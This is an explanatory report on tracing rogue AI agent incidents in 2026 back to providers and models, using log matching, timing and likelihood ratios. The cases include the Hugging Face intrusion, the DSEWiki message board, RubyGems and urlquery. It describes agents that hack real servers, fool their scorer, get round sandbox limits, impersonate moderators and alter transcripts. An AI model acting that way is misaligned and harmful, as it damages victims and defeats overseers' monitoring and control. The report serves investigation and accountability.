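Each time a harness calls a hosted model, the host can log the account, the API key, the time, the caller's IP address, the model name in the request and the checkpoint that generated the response. If the host also stores content, it has the prompt and the model's output, including any tool calls.

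A provider's stored prompts and outputs can show both what an agent sent to a victim's server and what it got back. If the agent sends a command and gets a password back, the command is in the model's output and the password is in the next prompt, with the other tool results. A search for either one should lead to the same session, and from there to an account.

Some of an agent's activity never passes through the model. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that an agent had installed a script on Hugging Face's machines to check for new commands every five seconds. Such a script can fill the victim's logs with requests that have no counterpart in the model host's logs, so an investigator should also search the host's logs for the text of the script.

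| What the victim has | What to send the provider | Where it could match |
|---|---|---|
| Commands, file names and web addresses | The exact text, both as received and decoded | Model outputs and tool calls |
| Times of requests | Times in UTC, with any known clock error | Times of calls to the model |
| Stolen credentials | The credentials, once they no longer work, or hashes of them | Later prompts and outputs |
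| Files the agent left | A hash of each file, and the full text of any script | Files the host stored, and model outputs |
| Accounts the agent made or used | User names, email addresses and storage locations | Tool calls and their results |
| API keys from the operator's files | The exact key | Account and billing records |

The most useful strings to search for are ones that nobody else would type, because a search for an everyday command would return a vast number of innocent sessions. For example, agents in OpenAI's test called one of their administrator accounts karchive7dee-admin, and a search for that name should return almost nothing unrelated.

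The times of model calls can identify a session even if the host has deleted the content. Suppose an unrelated agent calls its model at random, about once every 30 seconds. It has about a 12% chance of making a call within two seconds of a particular command in the victim's log. Among 100,000 such agents, about three would match all of five commands by chance, but almost certainly none would match all of ten. This method works only if the host's and victim's clocks agree and the harness acts soon after each model response.

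A victim's own investigation can also produce false matches in a provider's records. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A provider that later searched its records for those commands could have found Hugging Face's own account. Victims should tell the provider which accounts they used to analyse the attack.

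### Why a shared secret is stronger than a shared style

Many customers use the same model, so even a perfect match of style can identify only the model, not the session. Matching a stolen credential against the provider's records can identify the session that handled it.

Such a match is almost certainly not a coincidence, because a random key of 20 letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values. An uninvolved company could still have the key if it leaked, if another thief passed it on, or if the investigator's own enquiry put it in the logs. Suppose these possibilities give an uninvolved company a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the key in its agents' files, while an involved company has a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 900. By comparison, the text classifier's answer of "GPT-OSS-120B" was only about 20 times as probable if the text came from that model as if it came from its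 smaller relative.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is an illustration, and the true figure depends on who else could have had the secret. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Anyone could have found those, so a match on one of them would be fairly weak evidence. A match on a credential that had never left Hugging Face's production systems before the attack would be much stronger evidence.

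Victims can strengthen the test by sending the provider only some of the stolen credentials. If a victim sends five of ten and the provider finds the other five in the same session, the provider can't have got them from the enquiry. Each credential should also appear in the provider's records after the theft and before the victim gave it to anyone.

### How the companies traced the Hugging Face intrusion

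Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before disclosing it on 16 July 2026. The disclosure described the break-in only in general terms and did not include any stolen credentials, account names or server names that another company could have compared with its own records.

However, Hugging Face had unusually good evidence. While stopping the attack, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server they had taken over and used as a base. According to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered about 17,600 actions, matched them with its own platform logs and deciphered most of the encrypted payloads.

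On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI.) OpenAI's own systems held the records that could have identified the attacker, but OpenAI does not report searching them for a connection to the attack at that point.

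At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving Artifactory, the package repository its agents used to install software. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, and began stopping the test runs that evening. They saw no link to Hugging Face. The agents had set off the alert with an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, separate from the Hugging Face attack.

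On 20 July, OpenAI's responders examined files from a third-party storage account that the agents had used to hold stolen data and attack tools. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion. It had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

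| What both companies had | Why it pointed to OpenAI | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Two credentials | Hugging Face's intruder had taken them, and OpenAI found them among its agents' files | Someone else copied them, since the agents stored some stolen secrets, encrypted, in public places |
| The storage account | The agents in OpenAI's test and Hugging Face's intruder both used it | Another intruder used it too, since its password had leaked in a public archive |
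| The Artifactory hostname | It belonged to a server inside OpenAI's research systems | An outside attacker had taken over the server and used it as a relay |

OpenAI's transcripts contain the agents' commands and their reasoning about the attack, which makes it untenable to blame an outsider. An outsider would also have needed control of OpenAI's server, the leaked storage password and the same stolen credentials, all in the same few days. The relay would have been a natural suspicion if the hostname had been the only evidence. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied about 1,300 of the transcripts and estimate that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

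The exact credentials and dates also mattered because OpenAI's records contained a false lead. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run had used other leaked Hugging Face credentials to create repositories on the site. A broad search for agents using Hugging Face accounts would have found these agents, but OpenAI has no evidence linking them to the July intrusion.

Hugging Face's reconstructed timeline starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, about six hours before OpenAI's first confirmed code execution on the outside server. Hugging Face counted submissions to the server as well as commands run on it, which may explain the gap. By 03:32 an agent had posted instructions for exploiting the server, so earlier attempts are plausible.

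Chance played a large part in this attribution. The agents had finished with Hugging Face by 13 July, and OpenAI made the connection only because other agents set off an alarm on 19 July. Without that alarm, Hugging Face could have spent months looking for a criminal group. OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, its staff linked suspicious network scanning to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop.

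### Separating the two models

The shared credentials, storage account and hostname identified OpenAI but could not show which of its models had acted. ExploitGym ran tens of thousands of agents on several models, and agents on different models exchanged credentials and techniques through the message board. One model could therefore carry out an attack with a credential that another had stolen.

OpenAI could tell the models apart because it had launched every run and knew which model each one used. The METR investigation's chart of the attack also labels agents by the model they started on, either GPT-5.6 Sol or the internal research model. Identifying the models by their behaviour would have been unreliable, because one GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced an exploit that an agent on the research model had already used, and the two attacks may have looked much the same to Hugging Face.

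According to OpenAI's report, the research model carried out the main chain of attack, from the first stolen files to the private code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol agents did less. One checked leaked credentials and created a repository. Another ran code on a production machine but failed to get wider access, and two others read rows from private datasets. The version in the test had reduced safeguards, so its behaviour there is not good evidence of what the commercial product would do.

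OpenAI's public description of the models became more exact over time. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which readers could easily have taken for the company's next product. A week later, it said this was an internal prototype never meant for release, and that no model planned for release had helped exploit Hugging Face. According to the full report, the research model played the main role. By the time that report came out, OpenAI had withdrawn the whole model family.

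A third model attacked Artifactory on 19 July. It belonged to the same family as Astra, which was then OpenAI's next model, but had different post-training, so an outsider who learned only the family name might have blamed the wrong model.

### How Anthropic found its own incidents

Anthropic worked in the other direction, from its own records to the victims. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's announcement prompted the company to check its own hacking tests. It started on 23 July, and by 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. It eventually reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

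The tests ran in an environment from an outside company, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic knew which model had produced each transcript, so it could immediately name Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. It still had to identify and contact the victims, which it began doing on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

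In one case, a victim might have had little evidence of which provider was involved. Mythos 5 registered with a free email service, opened an account on PyPI (the public registry of Python software), and uploaded a malicious package. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The company could have recovered the package and the uploader's account name, but neither would necessarily have led to Anthropic. PyPI and the email service might have supplied a login address, which would probably have led to the testing environment.

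The July review was incomplete. On 9 September, Reuters reported a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes the model as an early checkpoint, a more exact identification than any behaviour-based method could be expected to give. Anthropic found the incident in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the wider search covered 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as the July review.

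If a provider finds nothing, an investigator should ask which records it searched, over what dates and for what. The time between an incident and the search also matters. OpenAI made its match nine days after its agents first got data out of Hugging Face's servers, while Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case. If Anthropic had deleted test transcripts after 30 days, it would probably never have found that case.

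### Where provider records run out

If the operator runs a model on private hardware, as the BOSSAI attacker did, no provider has logs of its use. The developer of an open-weight model can help identify the weights, but it can't say who used them.

Hosted models can leave a gap too, because hosts often delete customers' logs quickly. In 2025, OpenAI's standard policy was to keep API content for up to 30 days for abuse monitoring. Approved customers could have a zero-retention agreement, under which the host does not store prompts and outputs after answering. The host may still have billing records and call times, which makes comparing times more useful.

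An investigator should ask the provider to preserve its records before arguing about access to them. In criminal cases, the authorities can sometimes require preservation. A US law, 18 U.S.C. § 2703(f), lets a government agency require a provider to keep records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while the agency seeks a court order. The EU's Regulation 2023/1543, which has applied since 18 August 2026, provides for preservation for 60 days and normally requires a company to hand over evidence within ten days. Neither law can recover records the provider has already deleted, and a model host might dispute whether they apply to it, because lawmakers wrote both mainly for communication and storage services.

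Agents may also tamper with the records. METR found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different attempts or different copies of the logs, but an investigator shouldn't assume so. Small alterations would not change the record of which model OpenAI had assigned to a run, since that record comes from the system that launched the run. But they could change which agent appears to have run a command, so important commands need checking against the victim's logs or another record the agent couldn't reach.

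Providers also have reasons not to look hard for a match. A match can bring lawsuits, scrutiny from regulators and bad publicity, and a victim who never learns of it can't complain. OpenAI and Anthropic both came forward within about a week of making the connection, and Anthropic did so even though the victims it had reached knew nothing. Those are good signs, but we can't count the cases in which a company found a match and kept quiet.

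A provider also has an interest in how the public understands the cause. Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and operations than a failure of the model's alignment. The false statement about internet access supports that view. But Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, which suggests the model was part of the problem. Outsiders would need the transcripts, and preferably access to the models, to decide how much weight to give each explanation.

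### Duties to keep records and report incidents

No general rule in the EU or the United States requires a model host to keep every customer's prompts in case an investigator needs them. European data protection law pushes the other way, since companies must not keep personal data for longer than they need it. The rules written for AI are narrower:

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
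| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and business users of high-risk systems | Keep automatic logs under their control for at least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents within 15 days, and sooner in the gravest cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Document serious incidents and report them without undue delay |
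| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed it | Make a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, and keep the documentation for five years |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The six-month rule would help an investigator most, but it applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring. An ordinary coding or browsing agent usually falls outside it. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

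Reports under the Code of Practice come closest to what an attribution needs, because they must identify the model involved and describe the chain of events. The Code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. Its reporting duties may not cover OpenAI's unreleased research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, so its part in the intrusion is a stronger basis for a report.

SB 53 sets a high threshold for a critical safety incident. The definition covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, as well as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so whether it qualifies depends largely on how one reads the deception clause. The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, but that exclusion may not apply here because ExploitGym tested hacking.

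The Code's five-day deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so neither starts if the developer never searches its records. Requiring developers to search promptly when a victim supplies specific strings, and to answer in writing, would partly fix this. The reports also go to public authorities, and SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, so a victim may still not learn which model attacked it.

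### The case for independent investigation

In the first days after OpenAI's announcement, outsiders had little except the company's summary. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on 23 or 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but didn't say when it would be released. OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood work at its offices for a total of six days. The researchers took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

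The researchers found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's first statement had described models trying to steal the answers to their test. This affects what the developer should fix, because hiding the answers better would not remove the agents' main reason for breaking in.

OpenAI set most of the limits on the researchers' access. It could redact anything that wasn't public, and it allowed no more than 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI invited the researchers back twice after they raised questions about the data and its gaps. The data they received was still missing a small share of the relevant activity. It was also far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes.

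METR did not check how OpenAI had matched its records with Hugging Face's, because OpenAI's investigation was outside METR's scope. The attribution to OpenAI is still well supported, because Hugging Face found the same evidence separately and OpenAI had no obvious reason to accept blame falsely. Dividing responsibility between the two models depends more on OpenAI's records, although METR had transcripts from both models.

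METR also acknowledges that it worried a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not face the same pressure.

Companies have fair reasons to restrict access to full transcripts, which can contain working exploits, victims' private data and details of how a company trains its models. An investigator could still work on the company's premises, search for strings that the victim had supplied under seal, and publish only the matches, the dates and the model responsible. To check whether the search was complete, the investigator would also need a list of the databases searched and the retention settings for each, which wouldn't reveal any exploits.

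## Combining the evidence into a finding

An investigator may have to reach a conclusion without an answer from the provider, using weaker signals such as a name, a classifier's result, a network address and a date. Several signals that all fit one company can look decisive even if most of them would fit other companies just as well.

### From signals to a probability

The first step is to list everything that could have produced the traces. If they seem to come from company X's model, the list should usually include:

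- X's own agents
- a customer's agents running on X's model
- a derivative of X's model, or another company's model trained on its outputs
- an unrelated model whose operator told it to use X's name
- a person, or someone who planted the evidence afterwards

The investigator then estimates how common each explanation is before considering the signals (the base rate) and how probable each signal is under each explanation. For any two explanations, Bayes' rule gives:

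odds after the evidence = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

Each LR is a likelihood ratio. LR₂ must compare the probability of the second signal under each hypothesis, given that the first has appeared. If the two signals share no cause, the first does not affect LR₂.

Suppose model A runs 5% of the agents that could have left a trace, and a classifier flags 96% of A's traces and wrongly flags 4% of the others. Out of 10,000 agents, 500 run A, and the classifier flags 480 of them. It also flags 380 of the other 9,500. A accounts for 480 of the 860 flagged agents, or about 56%, even though the classifier is right 96% of the time. In odds, the prior of 1/19 multiplied by the likelihood ratio of 24 (96% / 4%) gives 24/19.

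A second piece of evidence might be a browser fingerprint that appears in 60% of visits from A's agents and 3% of visits from others, a ratio of 20. If it is independent of the classifier's result, about 288 of A's 480 flagged agents will have it, along with about 11 of the other 380 flagged agents. Finding the fingerprint on a flagged agent therefore raises the probability that the agent is A's to about 96%.

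But suppose 180 of those 380 agents are impostors. They run a cheaper model trained on A's outputs, in a copy of A's usual browser, so they show the fingerprint as often as A's agents do. Then 108 of the impostors show the fingerprint, as do six (3%) of the other 200 agents. The fingerprint is twice as common among A's flagged agents (60%) as among the others (30%), so its ratio is 2 and the result is about 72%. The impostors make up less than 2% of all the agents that don't run A, so the investigator could easily have overlooked them when measuring the 3%.

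The base rate matters as much as the second signal:

| Share of agents running model A | Classifier alone | With an independent signal of ratio 20 | With a second signal worth only 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 83% | 33% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% | 72% |
| 20% | 86% | 99% | 92% |

The relevant share is the model's share of the agents that could have taken the action in question. A model that runs a fifth of all shopping agents may run very few of the agents that attack servers, because it refuses such work.

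The classifier's ratio is uncertain too. The studies of browser agents found that a classifier can lose most of its accuracy in an unfamiliar harness. If the true ratio were 5 instead of 24, the first result would be 21%, and the independent second signal would raise it only to 84%. An investigator who can't test the classifier in the right harness should report the range of results.

### Signals that share a cause

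To check for a shared cause, an investigator can ask whether one decision or event could have produced both signals. If an operator writes a false name into a system prompt, that name may turn up in a thousand messages, but those messages are only one piece of evidence about who the operator is. Training a model on Claude's answers may lead it both to write like Claude and to call itself Claude.

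Imitation limits how strong a signal can be. If a share p of the traces from other sources are perfect imitations, no signal that the imitators copy can have a likelihood ratio above 1/p. If one in ten of those traces is an imitation, the limit is 10, however rare the signal was before it was imitated. Evidence that an impostor would find hard to copy, like the stolen credentials in the Hugging Face case, can therefore be stronger than a long list of similarities.

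### Separate answers for provider, model and checkpoint

The 96% in the example is the probability that the agent ran model A. If half of the remaining 4% belongs to other models from A's developer, the probability that the model came from that developer is 98%. Suppose a further test gives a 70% chance that an agent running A used a particular checkpoint. The probability that the agent used that checkpoint is then 0.96 × 0.70, or about 67%. Writing only "96% confident" in the report would overstate the evidence for the checkpoint.

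The host and operator need their own figures, because identifying the model identifies neither of them.

### The German wiki

In late August 2026, researchers searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents found many on DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that the agents were OpenAI's own. The agents had been looking up facts in an environment that was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to post on the wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions.

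People hardly used the wiki, so the agents' edits were easy to tell from everyone else's. Identifying who ran the agents required several signals.

The agents said they came from OpenAI. Self-reports are weak evidence, particularly from agents that also impersonated the wiki's moderators, but this one makes OpenAI the obvious candidate to test.

About 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 edits to the wiki came from addresses in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to Reuters, OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other organisations. The number of edits adds very little evidence, because an operator usually chooses a cloud once and then sends everything through it. If a third of unrelated operators would have chosen Azure, the likelihood ratio favouring OpenAI over an unrelated operator is about 3, whether the wiki received 17 edits or 17,000.

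Visits to the wiki from addresses related to OpenAI began on 21 June. On 26 June, visits came from 33 of these addresses, and that day accounts for 30% of all the activity that Von Arx and colleagues ascribe to people at OpenAI. It is hard to think of an ordinary reason for so much interest in a nearly abandoned German wiki. However, someone who noticed the agents' names could have alerted OpenAI, and its staff would then have looked at the site even if the agents belonged to another company, so the visits and the names are not fully independent evidence.

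The agents stopped abruptly on 22 June, a day after the first of these visits. They had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, and they returned only on 1 and 2 July. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, that similar activity on an unrelated web service collapsed the same day. The wiki's administrator had been deleting the agents' pages, which might explain why they stopped editing the wiki but not the collapse on the other service. Either someone in control of the agents stopped them or their task ended.

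The tasks usually had five questions, and in one example the agents had nearly 16 minutes for the first, then a long break, then about a minute for each later answer. A developer training or testing a model might have a reason to set that timetable, but a business that needed the facts would not.

### Could a customer have run the agents?

Most of these signals would also fit an outside customer running OpenAI's models. The customer's agents might name OpenAI, and the customer could easily be using Azure, since Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models there. If OpenAI noticed the misuse, its staff might visit the wiki and then suspend the account, which would produce the same abrupt stop.

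The table gives rough ratios in favour of OpenAI's own agents over a customer's agents and over an unrelated company's agents. These ratios are judgements made for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

| Signal | Against an unrelated company's agents | Against a customer's agents on OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-given names | 3 | 1 |
| Azure addresses | 3 | 1 |
| Visits from OpenAI addresses, given the names | 5 | 2 |
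| Abrupt stop a day later | 10 | 1.5 |
| Timed, test-like tasks | 1 | 5 |
| All together | 450 | 15 |

Suppose that, of every ten such groups of agents, one is OpenAI's own, four belong to its customers and five are unrelated to OpenAI. With these ratios, the probabilities become 78% for OpenAI's own agents, 21% for a customer's and 1% for an unrelated company's. We could then be about 99% confident that the agents used an OpenAI model, but only 78% confident that OpenAI was running them.

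The second figure depends heavily on the test-like tasks. An outside company might also run timed tests on an OpenAI model, and if the test-like tasks had a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 5, the probability that OpenAI ran the agents would fall to 60%.

Anyone inside OpenAI could have settled the matter quickly from some details in the agents' posts. One post described how the agents' web traffic was filtered, and Willison concluded that it passed through an OpenAI proxy. OpenAI could check that description against its own configuration, but an outsider can't.

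eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that by 7 September OpenAI had confirmed the agents were its own. This is much stronger evidence than any outside signal, because OpenAI held the records and had strong reason to prefer another explanation. It effectively rules out the possibility that the agents belonged to an outside customer.

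Confirming the company doesn't identify the model, and the agents may not all have run on the same checkpoint. Fortune (2026) describes the agents' work as evaluation tasks, but Von Arx and colleagues weren't sure whether the agents were in training or testing. If they were in training, the weights would have changed over time, so the agents that posted in May and those that posted in June could have run on different checkpoints of the same model.

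### Late disclosure and planted posts

Outsiders published the wiki findings on 4 September, 75 days after the first visits from OpenAI-related addresses. OpenAI's 26 August report on the Hugging Face attack did not mention the wiki. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki did not belong in that report because the two incidents were unrelated, and that OpenAI had acted in good faith.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, objects that OpenAI also left the wiki incident out of its 31 August reply to Congress, although one of the questions rather clearly covered such incidents. He calls the omission a cover-up. The spokesperson's explanation is more convincing for the technical report than for the letter, which did not have to be limited to Hugging Face.

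A provider's silence is weak evidence that it was not involved. If a company would stay silent about half of its own incidents for ten weeks, ten weeks of silence only halves the odds that the incident is its own. An investigator who ruled out OpenAI because its long August report didn't mention the wiki would have been wrong.

After the findings came out, someone added fake agent posts to the wiki. Anyone could read which names and topics the real agents had used, so they were easy to imitate. An investigator should work from a copy made before publication, or use the edit history to exclude everything added since. Von Arx and colleagues host their own copy of the pages and offer the data for download, so later readers can check a fixed version. That copy is missing some shorter messages because DSEWiki keeps only edits of more than 64 characters.

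Visits from OpenAI addresses after 4 September are very weak evidence, since staff would want to see what people were discussing. The same applies to new posts elsewhere that copy the agents' style. Investigators can protect future comparisons by leaving one or two distinctive features of the original traces out of their published report. A later trace that has all the published features but none of the withheld ones is probably an imitation.

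Errors in secondary sources can do as much damage as deliberate fakes. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, dates the takeover to spring 2024, two years too early. Anyone relying on that date would ask OpenAI to search the wrong logs and compare the posts with models that had long since been replaced. Sources also give different counts of the activity. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, while Von Arx and colleagues counted about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined, most of them on DSEWiki.

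### Finding the same agents elsewhere

Once the wiki posts were public, other people could use them as a reference sample. According to Reuters, investigators searched other sites for the same strings of data appearing at around the same time, for similar usernames, and for questions on the same obscure subjects, such as cancer prevalence in Iowa. The number of sites they found differed, but everyone Reuters spoke to had found more than ten. Reuters could not verify each site.

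These connections vary in strength. A long string of random characters that appears on two sites within minutes almost certainly has one source, though someone could have copied it. An interest in Iowa cancer rates is weaker evidence, because it might be a student's. Fortune (2026) describes nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, including hyperlinks to help other agents with their tasks. Such hyperlinks are better evidence than subject matter, because few human visitors would have a reason to add them.

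A search across the whole web will also turn up coincidences. If an investigator checks a million pages for a feature that appears by chance on one page in 100,000, about ten of the matches will be coincidences. Checking the matches for a second feature that wasn't part of the search can help eliminate them.

How researchers search can also affect what they find. Mowshowitz reports that the researchers looked for message boards partly by asking Sol, an OpenAI model, where it would go if it went rogue. This was a sensible way to find OpenAI's agents, but it might miss other companies' agents if they prefer different sites. Finding many sites this way therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's agents misbehave more often than other companies' agents.

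### RubyGems

RubyGems is the main public registry for code packages in the Ruby programming language. In May 2026, it received so many malicious packages that it closed registration for four days. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* attributed them to unnamed "threat actors". Security companies couldn't work out the purpose, because the packages used elaborate methods to collect British local council documents that were already public.

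In September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) linked the packages to OpenAI in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. The uploads began on 5 May, and the agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May. Another 83 followed on 18 June.

Kitts and colleagues ran some of the packages through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which rated them entirely AI-written. They point out that this is evidence that agents were involved, but not that OpenAI was. A criminal group using any capable model could have produced the same result.

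Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 gave "oai" as their author. The letters are less likely to mean the Open Archives Initiative here, whose protocol lets libraries share catalogue records, because some names contained "chatoai" and one package gave a contact address starting with "openai". Still, an operator could have chosen all of these names, and hundreds of similar names may come from one instruction or from agents copying each other.

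Some names include a number that appears to be a Unix timestamp, the count of seconds since the start of 1970. The number in oaitest1778473828 corresponds to 04:30 UTC on 11 May 2026, which fits the registry's record of when the flood began. This helps check the dates, but it doesn't identify whoever chose the name.

The targets and methods provide better evidence. The packages collected the same sort of public information as the wiki agents and used some of the same tricks, including a particular service for reading web pages. The first known attempt by OpenAI's agents to edit a public wiki also took place on 11 May. In a blog post, Willison (2026) found this similarity the most convincing signal, given what the wiki case had already shown.

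There are good reasons to agree with him. An agent with a list of questions might go to great lengths to fetch a public council document it couldn't reach directly, while a criminal would have little reason to. His explanation therefore accounts for the feature that confused investigators in May. Imitation is also unlikely, because nobody had yet published the wiki agents' methods.

The similarity would be less convincing if the questions came from a public set that other developers also use, because another company's agents could then have looked for the same kinds of documents and discovered some of the same tricks. An investigator could check whether the questions behind the searches appear in any published benchmark. An exact question or string shared by a package and a wiki post would be much stronger evidence.

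The RubyGems finding depends partly on the wiki finding. In May, investigators had the packages but no confirmed sample of the agents' behaviour to compare them with. OpenAI's confirmation of the wiki agents gave them one. If that confirmation had been wrong, the names would still have pointed to OpenAI, but the targets and methods would not have linked the packages to the company.

OpenAI's confirmation covered the wiki but not RubyGems. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* on 15 September that the company was still investigating the RubyGems link. According to the summary of Muncaster (2026), *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, researchers "confirm" that OpenAI's agents uploaded the packages, but Kitts and colleagues wrote only that they believed this. They also left open whether the agents had succeeded in stealing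 users' keys.

According to Kitts and colleagues, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the attack. Willison thinks OpenAI either failed to find the attack in its logs or found it and decided not to tell RubyGems. Failing to find it would cast doubt on any search in which OpenAI found nothing, while deciding not to tell RubyGems would mean that investigators couldn't infer anything from OpenAI's silence.

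### The urlquery records

Cable and colleagues studied a different source, urlquery.net, which people use to check whether a web address is dangerous. The site publishes many of its scan results. Their report, published by the AI research lab Transluce, describes about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents using the service to reach pages they couldn't open directly. The scans run from November 2025 to September 2026.

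The records include three attempts to hack providers of public data, all by agents that seemed to be doing ordinary research. None appears to have succeeded, although the public records are incomplete and would not include private scans.

| Target | Date in 2026 | Link to the wiki agents |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | Not directly linked |
| Data USA, a site for US public statistics | 28 May | Linked by targets, tactics and timing |
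| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Linked by targets, tactics and timing |

The links to the wiki agents are specific. For example, one wiki page was about a Data USA question on cashiers with master's degrees, and the Australian attempt came during the wiki's busiest week. Earlier reporting had also shown agents visiting the New Mexico library, but Cable and colleagues did not claim a direct link there. Leaving that attempt out makes the other two attributions more believable, because the three attempts look alike in many ways and it would have been easy to attribute them all to the same agents.

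Cable and colleagues were also more cautious about older activity. On 6 March, something tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics, using a more elaborate method each time the previous one failed. The last method it used also appears in thousands of scans from mid-April onwards, many of them aimed at the wiki agents' data sources. Those scans dropped sharply on the same day as the wiki activity. The March activity is therefore linked to OpenAI only through the later scans.

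Each step in such a chain adds some doubt. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the March scan came from the same agents as the April scans, and a 90% chance that the April scans came from the same agents as the wiki posts. Even if OpenAI certainly ran the wiki agents, the chance that the March scan was OpenAI's would be only 81% on this evidence.

The scans from November 2025 are weaker evidence still. They were simpler attempts to find theme park statistics and Thai government data, and many kinds of automated software could have made them. Cable and colleagues are less confident that the same agents were involved. They also suggest that the agents may have learned their methods over one or more training runs, but describe the evidence only as consistent with that idea.

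A later investigation also went further back than the wiki reports. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the forensics company Asymmetric Security attributed activity on 55 sites between March and 20 September to OpenAI's agents. If Asymmetric relied on the same public scans as Cable and colleagues, the two findings share a source, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Separate server logs from some of the 55 sites would be much better confirmation.

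### What OpenAI had confirmed

On the day Cable and colleagues published their findings, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think the announcement probably covered the attempt they had found, but reports with similar descriptions can concern different events.

Two days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and US Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. It found no access to accounts or non-public information at the SEC. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce had also found activity aimed at other federal and state agencies, some of it "not clearly attributable to OpenAI".

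| Activity | What outside researchers concluded | OpenAI's position in late September 2026, unless dated |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki | OpenAI's own agents | Confirmed |
| RubyGems | Probably OpenAI's agents | Investigating on 15 September |
| Australian health institute | The same agents as on the wiki | Acknowledged Australian incidents that probably include it |
| SEC and Census Bureau | Transluce had brought some further details to OpenAI | Disclosed by OpenAI |
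| US Department of Education | Agents that appeared to be OpenAI's tried and failed to hack a website | Reviewing Transluce's report |
| Other US federal and state sites | Agents, some not clearly OpenAI's | Reviewing Transluce's report |

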